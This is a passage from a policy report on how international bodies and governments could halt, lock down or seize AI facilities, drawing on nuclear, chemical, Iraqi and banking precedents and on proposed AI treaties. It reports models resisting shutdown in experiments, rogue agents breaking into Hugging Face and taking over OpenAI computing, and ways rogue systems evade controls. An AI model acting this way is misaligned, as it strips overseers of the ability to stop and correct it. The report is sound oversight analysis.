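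But Article 83 would be of little use in an emergency. The Commission had time for three months of correspondence because the company had confessed and the uranium was safe in Washington State, whereas the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face lasted three days. The Commission also had an accounting system that covered every batch of material. Its annual check at Lingen found that the physical stock matched the books to within about 0.1 percent, but a similar check would not reveal that a thief had copied model weights.

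*Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)*, a paper on how the Commission enforces the treaty, credits the Commission's powers for the lack of any detected major diversion of nuclear material since 1958. Those powers may well have helped, but the record would look the same if no European company had ever tried to divert material.

### Inspectors who can look but not take

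Most states have accepted much weaker arrangements. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. Its inspectors routinely visit the places a state has declared. Under the standard agreement of 1972, the agency can also ask for a special inspection elsewhere if it does not have enough information to do its job.

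The agency must first consult the state, and its inspectors get the extra access only if the state agrees. If the state refuses and the matter is urgent, the agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, can call on the state to comply. If the state still refuses, the board can report it to the Security Council. Inspectors may never force a door or remove material against the state's will. The owner of the plant has no formal role, because the agreement is between the agency and the state.

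In February 1993, IAEA director general Hans Blix asked North Korea to accept a special inspection. The agency's samples did not match the country's declared plutonium production, and satellite photographs pointed to two undeclared waste sites at Yongbyon. North Korea refused, and on March 12 it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council on April 1, but the resolution the Council adopted in May only urged it to reconsider. The inspectors did not get into the two sites. The request for a special inspection produced a clear public warning, but what happened next depended on what powerful states were willing to do.

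The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a stronger right of access on paper. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member state can demand a challenge inspection of any public or private facility in another member state. The inspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours of receiving the request.

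In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the OPCW's team arrives in the country. It must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and give them some access inside within 108 hours. It can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons through "managed access", for instance by removing papers, covering equipment or logging off computers. The inspectors then report what they find. If member states conclude that a state has broken the convention, they can suspend its rights, recommend collective measures, or take a grave case to the Security Council. Like the IAEA, the OPCW cannot seize anything. No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because the accuser would have to reveal its intelligence and would risk an inspection in return.

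*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites the IAEA and the OPCW as models for a worldwide system that could halt very large training runs. Inspectors could plausibly count chips, confirm that a declared data center had shut down, or look for an undeclared one. But the paper also calls for regulators to seize illicit chips, and neither body is a precedent for that, so national authorities would have to carry out the seizures.

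Delays and secrecy cause more trouble for AI inspections than for chemical ones. A laboratory can find residues from a chemical plant weeks later, but a data center's operator could delete a model and its logs well within 108 hours. Managed access would be an even bigger problem. A state may log off the computers in a chemical factory and still leave the reactors and pipes visible, but in a data center the computers hold most of what the inspectors came to see.

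### Iraq after the Gulf War

The Security Council gave international inspectors far greater powers over Iraq in 1991, soon after a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. On April 3 the Council adopted Resolution 687 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind states when it finds a threat to peace. The resolution made a formal ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons program, and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometers. Iraq accepted three days later. It remained under a trade embargo, which the Council would lift only once satisfied that Iraq had disarmed.

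This resolution required Iraq to grant access and to hand over its chemical and biological weapons to a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) for destruction or removal. Iraq also had to place material usable in nuclear weapons under the "exclusive control" of the IAEA. By February 1994, the IAEA had flown the last of the highly enriched uranium out of the country. At Al Muthanna, a former chemical weapons complex, Iraqi workers destroyed about 480,000 liters of chemical agents under UNSCOM's direction. In 1996, UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam, a biological weapons plant that Iraq had described as an animal feed factory.

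Iraq had nowhere to appeal and could only complain to the Security Council, whose members had written the terms. A further resolution made Iraq liable for the inspectors' costs. In the later *Kadi* cases, individuals got European courts to review measures that carried out UN sanctions, but a disarmed state had no similar option.

Even on these terms, the inspectors needed constant outside pressure on Iraq. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots at inspectors who were following trucks loaded with uranium enrichment equipment. In September another team found documents on the nuclear weapons program in a Baghdad building, and Iraqi forces held the team in the parking lot for four days before letting it leave with the documents. Iraq gave way each time because the Council's members might have resumed bombing. Iraq stopped cooperating in 1998. The inspectors left that December, and American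 and British air strikes began within hours. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and withdrew in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion.

Verifying that Iraq had no banned weapons left proved harder than destroying them. In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of its weapons without the supervision that the resolution required, and kept poor records. Inspectors spent years trying to account for those weapons. After the 2003 invasion, an American-led search found no stockpiles, so much of what the inspectors had been looking for no longer existed. If a government or company deleted model weights without witnesses, the deletion would be even harder to verify, because a deleted file leaves much less to examine than the missile fragments that inspectors could dig up in Iraq.

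The Iraqi case also raises concerns about the security of what inspectors collect. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's monitoring to spy on the Iraqi leadership, which badly damaged the commission's standing. If an international team took custody of leading model weights, its members' own governments would very much want them, and one disloyal member could copy the weights for their government.

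The UN Security Council could in principle use Chapter VII to control AI facilities, since it can decide for itself what threatens peace. But the leading developers are based in the United States and China, which both have a veto, and neither country is a defeated state under an embargo. The Council could conceivably order a lockdown of a data center in a country that has neither a veto nor a permanent member to protect it, but it would need the host state to cooperate or another state to use force.

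### The night Banco Popular changed hands

In 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), a European Union agency, showed how fast an international body can act when states have prepared for it. The EU created the SRB after the 2008 financial crisis to deal with failing banks in its banking union, which includes all the countries that use the euro. Resolution means restructuring or selling a bank without an ordinary bankruptcy. A 2014 regulation allows it only when the bank is failing or likely to fail, there is no reasonable prospect of a private solution, and the public interest requires it.

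Banco Popular, Spain's sixth-largest bank, met those conditions on the evening of June 6, 2017. Depositors had been withdrawing money for weeks, and the European Central Bank (ECB) determined that the bank was failing or likely to fail. That night the SRB adopted a plan that wiped out the shareholders and some bondholders and sold the bank to its competitor Santander for one euro. The European Commission endorsed the plan at about 6:30 the next morning. Spain's resolution authority carried it out, and the branches opened as usual.

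The SRB had adopted a resolution plan for the bank six months earlier, hired an outside valuer in May, and had the Spanish authority sound out buyers in the preceding days. The provisional valuation was still very rough, ranging from plus €1.3 billion to minus €8.2 billion, with a best estimate of minus €2 billion.

#### Hearing the owners first

Nobody consulted the shareholders before the resolution, and many sued. The EU's General Court dismissed five test cases in June 2022. It accepted that the resolution affected the shareholders' rights but held that the need to protect financial stability justified acting without hearing them first. Depositors would have learned from a public hearing that the bank was about to fail, and they would have withdrawn their money before the hearing ended. The Court of Justice dismissed further appeals in October 2024.

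The judges accepted the lack of a hearing because of what notice would do in that situation, which is narrower than a general rule that urgent orders need no hearing. Their reasoning could apply to some AI emergencies. If a thief or a hostile agent had access to a developer's systems, notifying the company in advance might give the thief or agent time to move the weights. But if only the company would learn of the order and it was cooperating, a hearing of an hour or two would be less dangerous than notifying a bank's depositors, and could prevent a mistake.

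#### Which act an owner can challenge

The ECB, the SRB and the Commission had all taken part in the decision, and the courts took seven years to settle which of them the owners should have sued. In 2021, in a case about the Latvian bank ABLV, the Court of Justice held that the ECB's finding that a bank is failing is only a preparatory step, so it cannot be challenged on its own. In June 2024 it held that the SRB's plan cannot be either, because the plan becomes binding only once the Commission endorses it. EU law does not let an agency make broad policy choices alone, so the Commission takes legal responsibility for them. Applicants who had sued only the SRB therefore lost, although the General Court had ruled their case admissible two years earlier.

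An international AI body would probably have a similar structure, with technical experts who identify the danger, an executive that drafts the order, and a political council that approves it. If its founding treaty doesn't specify which of these acts a developer can challenge and in which court, the developer could spend years finding out. Many international bodies are also immune from suit in national courts, so there may be no court that can hear the challenge.

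Ownership of a bank is a legal relationship, so officials could transfer Banco Popular by signing documents, and Spanish courts and registries recognized the new owner that morning. An AI agent, by contrast, keeps running whoever owns the server, until someone with technical control stops it. The SRB also had detailed records from the bank's supervisors, whereas no international body supervises AI developers. The owners of a profitable AI company would have much more to lose than those of a failing bank, whose shares may be worth nothing, and would probably have a stronger claim to a hearing.

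### Consent and coercion

| Case | Source of the power | Trigger | Who acted on site | What they could do | What the owner or state could contest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority | A treaty that nobody signed | None needed | The authority's own staff | Own and run mines and plants | Not settled | Blocked by 1948 |
| Euratom, Lingen | Treaty of 1957 | Breach of safeguards rules | Three administrators, with Germany's agreement | Instruct staff on safeguards | The decision, in court; an appeal suspended it by default | Four months, as ordered |
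| IAEA, North Korea | Safeguards agreement | Inadequate information | Nobody; the state refused | Ask for access, then report | The request itself, by refusing | Referral to the Security Council |
| OPCW challenge inspection | Treaty in force since 1997 | Another member's request | International inspectors | Inspect and report | The extent of access, not the inspection | No known use |
| Iraq | Security Council resolution after a war | Defeat and refusal to disarm earlier | UN and IAEA teams, with Iraqi labor | Take, remove and destroy | Nothing, before any court | Inspectors left in 1998 and 2003 |
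| Banco Popular | EU regulation of 2014 | A failing bank | Spain's resolution authority | Cancel shares and sell the bank | The Commission's endorsement, in court | Sold overnight |

International bodies gained actual control in three of these six cases. At Lingen and Banco Popular, the state had agreed to the power by treaty years before anyone knew which company it would be used on. In Iraq, the state had just lost a war and wanted an embargo lifted. No international body in these cases took control of a facility against the will of a state that had neither agreed in advance nor lost a war. Six cases are too few to establish a general rule, and other examples might complicate the pattern.

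The states that consented got something in return. Euratom's members got American uranium, and countries that use the euro got protection from each other's failing banks. Belfield suggests that access to advanced chips could serve the same purpose for AI, since governments could refuse to sell them to states that stay outside the system. This would give most countries a reason to join, but it would do little to persuade the state that controls the supply. The United States, which held that position over uranium in the 1950s, asked Europeans to accept inspection of American material but did not place its own weapons plants under anyone else's control.

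National officials also did much of the practical work. Germany had to approve the administrators at Lingen, and the Spanish authority carried out the sale of Banco Popular. Even under Article 81 of the Euratom Treaty, inspectors rely on the host state to get them into a site that refuses entry. An international AI body would probably depend on local police and engineers in the same way, so the host state could obstruct an order by doing nothing.

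A state can also withdraw its consent if the treaty allows it to leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and the Chemical Weapons Convention 90 days. When Britain left the European Union in 2020, it took its nuclear sites out of Euratom, including Dounreay in Scotland, whose nuclear accounts the European Commission had examined at a hearing under the safeguards rules in 1992. Three months' notice is tolerable when a state needs years to build a bomb. But a state that expected an order against its leading AI developer could give notice and train another model before its obligations ended. AI treaties would need a longer notice period, or a rule that existing orders stay in force after a state withdraws.

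## Proposed international bodies for AI and how they could take control

Proposals for an international body to govern AI differ mainly in how much control the body would have over a facility. An inspection agency could report a dangerous training run but not stop it. A proposed treaty led by the United States and China would let international officials order a halt. A joint project would put the largest facilities under government direction from the start.

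### An agency that inspects, backed by control of chips

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency with much the same tasks as the IAEA. It would set safety and security standards for the most advanced models, check that companies and governments follow them, and help more countries benefit from the technology. He expects it to grow slowly out of existing cooperation between government AI safety institutes. At first, its staff might only check that companies had published the documents they promised. Later they could monitor data centers remotely. In one method he describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to a random chip. A late answer suggests that the chip is busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing else about the work. On-site inspections would come last and might cover only a few randomly chosen racks, to check for tampering with the monitoring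 features.

Belfield's proposed agency could not stop a training run itself. National regulators would halt runs that broke the rules and could punish the companies responsible. The agency's influence over governments would come from a separate Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would refuse to export large numbers of the newest AI chips to any state that had not been certified as compliant. Belfield does not propose a scale of lighter penalties for lesser breaches, although a state could regain access to the chips by complying. He contrasts his agency with the International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023, which would certify countries rather than individual companies and data centers.

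Withholding chips is a serious threat over several years, because new chips soon outclass old ones, but it would do little in an emergency because chips already installed keep working. Belfield mentions a small extra processor that could change this by letting a chip work normally only while an outside party kept renewing a signed certificate. He has smuggled chips in mind, but it could also shut down a defiant data center without anyone entering it. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also build in caps on the total computing a cluster can perform. They concede that some of these mechanisms, particularly those that require new hardware, are not ready to use.

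Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies and exclude China. He cites the general antagonism between the United States and China, Chinese objections to American chip controls, and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency could do very little about a dangerous system in a Chinese data center.

### A treaty that halts large training runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much more drastic plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which includes the full text of a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. They want to stop progress toward it, possibly for decades, while letting people keep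 using existing models.

The terms are strict because of this view of the danger, and a reader who thinks extinction very unlikely will find many of them disproportionate. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10 percent chance would justify a halt, and that a halt would also reduce other risks, such as mass unemployment and war.

#### The limits on training and chips

The draft measures the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that the chips perform. It sets two main thresholds:

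- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the state must report the run in advance and give officials access to the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model, apart from exceptions that officials can grant for safe uses such as medical technology.

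A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. All these limits are well below current practice. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the maximum for a new model, and Belfield puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

To enforce these limits, each state would have to move every large group of AI chips into declared, monitored facilities within 120 days. "Large" means more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips, and big data centers could stay where they are.

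The figure of 16 comes from the training thresholds. Sixteen H100s running low-precision arithmetic at half their maximum speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. A hidden cluster of that size could therefore break the reporting rule but not practically carry out a prohibited run.

Better algorithms would gradually make this calculation out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, 16 chips could do the work of 432 after three years. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods and chips. To enforce this, officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. People in a free country may well find these measures harder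 to accept than the limits on chips, but without them the treaty would have to cover smaller and smaller computers.

#### Two governments and a technical body

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would make decisions by consensus and appoint a Director-General for four years to run the Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate the monitoring of chips, training and research. Either government could veto the technical body's decisions. Other states could join the treaty, but they would have no vote unless the council admitted them, and the council could amend the treaty without their agreement.

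The Director-General could immediately change the training thresholds, the 16-chip limit or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. A developer partway through a lawful training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP could learn that the ceiling had dropped to 10²³ that morning. The developer could not contest this under the draft, because only states can raise a dispute. Either government could presumably use its general veto on the council to cancel the change within the 30 days, but the text is unclear on this.

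The technical body could also pause a particular training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring revealed worrying abilities or behavior. Under another clause, if the body cannot verify how chips are being used, their owner must switch them off and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. This is an unusual trigger for a lockdown because officials need no evidence of danger, only a finding that their own methods are inadequate. The clause could close many data centers in the treaty's first years, before good monitoring technology exists.

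#### After a violation

A state that suspects a breach first notifies the other state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council can then investigate. If it finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

Protective Actions include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chip clusters, and military strikes on AI hardware. They are meant as a last resort, after measures such as sanctions, except when time is short. But the draft does not require a member state to get the council's permission first. The state needs credible evidence that somebody is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the treaty, and the draft defines any unauthorized development above the limits as pursuing superintelligence. The state must publish its targets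 and its conditions for stopping as soon as security permits. The council reviews the action afterwards.

The council decides by consensus, and the draft has no rule that a member must stand aside from its own case, so the council could not find China or the United States in breach unless that government agreed. It would be just as hard for a review to condemn an American or Chinese strike that turned out to be a mistake.

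The legal basis for using force against non-members is also weak. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter. The article refers to an armed attack, but they argue that AI may develop too quickly for states to wait for one. Members could promise not to retaliate against each other, but a treaty cannot bind a state that never joined, and many governments would reject the idea that training a model justifies bombing a data center.

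### A joint project that absorbs private developers

Governments could avoid many of these confrontations if they ran the most dangerous work themselves. Belfield describes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies would together build the largest clusters and train the most advanced models. His closest analogy is the F-35 fighter program, which the American government leads and its allies help fund.

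The project would absorb private developers by controlling the supply of chips. Manufacturers would sell their newest chips to the project first, and perhaps eventually only to the project. Once the project had trained a model on the chips, it could pass them on to licensed companies and public agencies. A developer could stay outside and train smaller models, but it would lack the hardware to compete with the project. Belfield considers outright nationalization very unlikely, because buying the companies at market value would cost trillions of dollars and taking them without payment would meet strong legal and political resistance.

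The clusters would be in the United States, under American security. The American government would probably consult allies and companies but make the final decisions itself. If a training run went wrong, its managers could stop it without an emergency order. The Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 would have had the same advantage, but here one government would hold most of the control. An ally that wanted a run stopped could only argue for it or threaten to withdraw.

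That control would also weaken after training. Belfield suggests that the project might send finished model weights to licensed organizations in each participating country, which would run them for local users. Shutting down the main site would not stop those copies.

Belfield ranks the joint project above private and purely national ones for safety and legitimacy but last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgment, and he accepts that going from perhaps four leading developers to one would concentrate power further. Scher and colleagues object to starting such a project now because nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system safe, whoever runs it. However, they list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting their ban.

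### A site that refuses to stop

Suppose a company in a smaller member state has approval to train a model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP on 1,000 H100s. At the speed assumed above, this would take about six days. On the third day, tests show that the unfinished model can break into other computers without help. Officials tell the company to stop, and it refuses.

| | MIRI's draft treaty | An agency on the IAEA pattern |
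|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The technical body orders a pause, which the United States or China can veto | The national regulator; the agency can only report a breach |
| Who enters | Inspectors are already there, but have no stated power to disconnect anything | Inspectors, if the host state lets them in |
| Whose police act | The host state's | The host state's |
| Who holds the weights | The developer, plus the technical body if it has asked for copies | The developer |
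| If the host state objects | A council finding, sanctions and surrender of hardware; any member may take Protective Actions | A finding of non-compliance, an end to chip exports, and perhaps a referral to the Security Council |
| If the United States or China objects | Its veto can cancel the pause and block any finding | Its Security Council veto can block binding measures |

In both cases the host state's police have to make the company obey. Even this duty is somewhat unclear in the MIRI draft. It requires a state to halt a run it discovers "above the designated thresholds", which seems to refer mainly to undeclared runs. Officials could argue that the clause also covers this run, because it exceeds 10²² FLOP. They could also tell the state to have the chips switched off if the company stopped cooperating with the monitoring.

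If the host state sides with the company, the run will probably finish, because it has three days left and the state has five days to explain itself. With 10,000 chips, the whole run would take about 14 hours. The draft's deadlines are short for diplomacy, as Scher and colleagues intend, but long compared with the time a large data center needs to train a model of this size. Another member could attack the site without waiting for the council, but it might reasonably hesitate to bomb an ally's data center over a disputed test result.

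Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China must both approve a run before it starts, but either can apparently keep it going by vetoing a pause. It would be safer if either government could stop a run and both had to agree to restart it. Each could then obstruct the other's developers, but the draft already gives them that power over new runs.

An agency modeled on the IAEA could do even less. The company's own regulator might stop the run within an hour if it chose to. If it did not, the agency could publish its finding and chip exporters could refuse future sales, but neither step would affect the 1,000 chips already in use. The main benefit would be warning other governments, which could start protecting their own networks.

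Remote control of the chips would change the outcome under either design, because shutting them down would no longer depend on the host state's police. The MIRI draft allows for hardware that would let the Executive Council disable chips if it could not verify compliance. The council's two members would still have to agree, and anyone who stole the codes could switch off data centers around the world.

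### The obstacles and what proponents answer

#### Consent and vetoes

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to accept their treaty, and that the United States would have to give up its lead in AI. They predict that leaders will change their minds once they understand the danger, but the failure of the Baruch Plan in 1946 suggests that understanding a danger may not be enough. Their treaty improves on that plan by having both governments declare and move their chips during the same 120 days, so neither would have to disarm first.

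A pause by one country would not achieve much. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the most advanced Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, developers in another country might catch up in a couple of years.

They defend the small council by arguing that a treaty is easier to adapt when few governments have to agree. The two governments would also be unlikely to join a body that could outvote them on national security. But the veto makes some ordinary tasks harder than they are under existing treaties. For example, a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site would need the consent of both council members, whereas no single state can block one under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

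#### Verification technology

An inspector can see that a data center is running but can't easily tell what its chips are doing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure monitoring features for chips would take two to five years to develop, and they know of no significant progress in the year after the estimate was published. Until such features exist, Scher and colleagues would rely on on-site inspectors, measurements of power and network traffic, and spot checks that rerun a declared job to see whether the results match.

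Another proposal in the draft is to connect the chips with slow cables. Chips exchange far more data during training than when answering users' questions, so a slow network would make large training runs impractical while leaving existing services available. This seems one of the more useful ideas because it would work before an emergency and not depend on anyone obeying an order.

Data centers with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, and intelligence agencies could probably find those with about 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether agencies could find sites with 1,000 chips and expect serious difficulty below 100, although their proposed treaty covers any cluster of more than 16. To find the smaller clusters, they would use sales records, domestic police work and protection for whistleblowers, including asylum.

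A more basic problem is that the draft mostly regulates training. In August 2025, its writers judged that running existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the development of superintelligence much. They warned that if a model could cause a catastrophe in use, officials would also have to control its use, which would require more invasive monitoring. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so while running, not during training. That attack was far from a catastrophe, but a limit on new training would not have stopped it, and the case for monitoring use is now stronger.

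#### Secrets exposed to rivals

Under the MIRI draft, officials would see a developer's training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's data centers. The inspectors may not remove data or storage devices. But the technical body can ask for copies of the model during training, and a separate clause requires that body to give both governments all information relevant to compliance. Another article denies states access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. A final treaty would have to state that the duty to share does not cover model weights.

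Scher and colleagues would protect secrets by having officials review sensitive material on site, logging everyone who sees it, and using more automated monitoring at military facilities. Belfield prefers remote methods that do not reveal the content of the work. He notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. AI companies would have at least as much to lose, and their governments would probably support them.

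#### States that stay out or leave

Both plans use access to chips to persuade states to join. The MIRI draft assumes that members will refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders, and Belfield wants to prevent any country from becoming a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. These restrictions may work for some time, but they also give excluded states a reason to smuggle chips or build their own. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, would be difficult to include because China would object to treating it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and suggest a similar arrangement.

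A member could leave the MIRI treaty with 12 months' notice, four times as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. During that year it would have to destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or place them under council-approved control. A state determined to build superintelligence is unlikely to do this voluntarily, so Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centers, or members could keep important equipment in third countries that would confiscate it if the owner withdrew.

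### Where diplomacy stands

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign their treaty all at once. They outline a hypothetical route that begins with a joint American and Chinese declaration on responsible AI. The two governments would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems each year, and give notice of very large training runs. Only then would they negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them.

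Diplomacy toward such bodies is still at an early stage. On September 25, 2026, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Two days before the announcement, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the UN Security Council, the Associated Press reported.

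An incident channel could help if runaway agents from one country attacked computers in the other, because the victim might otherwise mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. The channel alone would not let either government inspect a data center or stop a model. Advance notice of large training runs would demand more of both governments, but any international body meant to halt such runs would need it.

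## Carrying out a lockdown or a seizure

An emergency order does not stop an AI system until the people with technical control act on it. Officials have to find the system, reach everyone who runs part of it, stop it without causing a second emergency, and check that it has stopped. If they seize it, they also have to guard it. The June 2026 order to Anthropic tested little of this, because the company ran the models itself and complied within hours.

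### Finding the system and serving the order

Officials may know what a rogue agent is doing long before they know where it is running. In July, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems six days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended. To find an unknown source, investigators have to trace the attack's traffic to particular servers and then find out who rents them.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods of monitoring and controlling AI hardware by how ready they are. Of these, the most useful for a lockdown or seizure is cloud companies' billing records, which are available now and show which customer is using which chips, for how long, and with how much power and network traffic. But each provider sees only its own customers, and firms that run their own machines don't appear in any provider's records. Power meters can show that a large site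 is busy, but not whether it is running AI or something else, such as a climate simulation. Tamper-resistant counters inside the chips would need 18 months to four years of development, and another four years to become widespread.

Officials also lack a complete list of data centers. Harvard researchers had to use satellite images to identify 403 of the largest American ones, according to Brownstein in *New Research Reveals Electricity Consumption and Carbon Emissions Behind Hyperscale Data Centers*. Their data end in April 2025, and the number of such sites has more than doubled since, according to CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity*. A government could compile a better list by demanding records from utilities, but a list of very large sites would not show which customer of a shared data center was running a dangerous agent.

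The order then has to reach the developer, the deployer, the cloud company and the data center operator, preferably at the same time. Each recipient also has to know that the order is real. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. An engineer on a night shift could make a similar mistake if someone called claiming to be a federal official. Officials could reduce this risk with little effort by agreeing in advance on contacts and a way to confirm orders.

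### The six-rung ladder

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to a rogue system on a ladder, ending with the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from the network or revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has accounts or keys that nobody knows about |
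| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, operator of a shared site | There are many connections to block, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
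| 6 | Cut off grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Revoking credentials can block a model's actions because, as Perez explains, a model only produces output, and ordinary software turns that output into an action. A model asked to send an email writes a request, and a separate program with access to the account sends it. If the cloud company cancels that program's access, the email does not go out, whatever the model writes.

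These external controls matter because a model may not stop when told to. Perez cites experiments in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Those tests were artificial, and resistance was much less common, at about 16 percent, in a benchmark built from realistic and harmless situations. The experiments show that resistance is possible, though not that it is common, and that possibility is reason enough to use controls the model cannot change.

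Officials would consider cutting the power only if the earlier steps had failed. Colgan and colleagues describe four ways this could happen. The developer might refuse to act, be unable to act, or have lost control of its own monitoring and credentials, or the people involved might not agree in time that they had lost control. A capable system could cause several of these failures at once by deceiving or pressuring the people responsible.

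There is some evidence of a developer losing control of its own systems. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in November that the agents in the July incident had taken control of a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI still stopped them itself, without anyone having to force a disconnection, so the case in which all the earlier steps fail remains hypothetical.

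Officials do not have to escalate one step at a time. If agents were already inside hospital networks, it might be better to disconnect an entire site immediately and restore service to innocent customers afterwards than to spend a day looking for the right account.

### Why cutting the power is a weak backstop

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a rogue system's electricity fast enough today. If the companies did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court to force a shutdown, which takes time. American legislators wrote emergency electricity powers mostly to maintain the power supply, so these powers are little help in cutting it off. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, for example, lets the energy secretary order companies to generate and deliver power in an emergency.

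This conclusion applies to a moderately dangerous system running on American hardware that officials can identify. Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a much greater emergency. The moderate case still matters because a government is most likely to hesitate when the danger is serious but not overwhelming.

Even a lawful order to cut a data center's power might not shut it down. Data centers have backup power to keep serving customers when the grid fails, and Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which it kept sites running after they lost their grid connection. An order to the utility would only switch the site to its generators. Diesel generators eventually run out of fuel, but some companies are now building gas turbines as a main source of power. Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in turbines at its new sites, according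 to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. To stop such a site from outside, officials would also have to order the gas supplier to cut it off.

A sudden disconnection could also harm other electricity users. In July 2024, a power line fault in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to their own power almost simultaneously, and the grid lost some 1,500 megawatts of demand. In May 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, issued a high-level alert about large, abrupt changes in demand like this one. According to *Why is NERC so worried about data centers?* (Roberts, 2026), these changes can spread and cause widespread blackouts. Officials should warn the grid operator before they disconnect a large site, and reduce its load gradually if the danger allows.

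If an operator refuses to shut down a data center, the surest way to stop it is probably to send people inside to switch off the machines and the generators. They would need help from the operator's engineers or others who know the site equally well. A lockdown without the operator's cooperation may therefore require officials to occupy the site briefly, which comes close to seizure.

### Stopping safely and keeping the evidence

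An abrupt stop can cause the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. Perez compares AI agents to chemical plants, where cutting the power during a reaction can release toxic gas, so trained operators shut them down in a set sequence. A stopped AI agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent to other computers, and someone has to find and cancel them.

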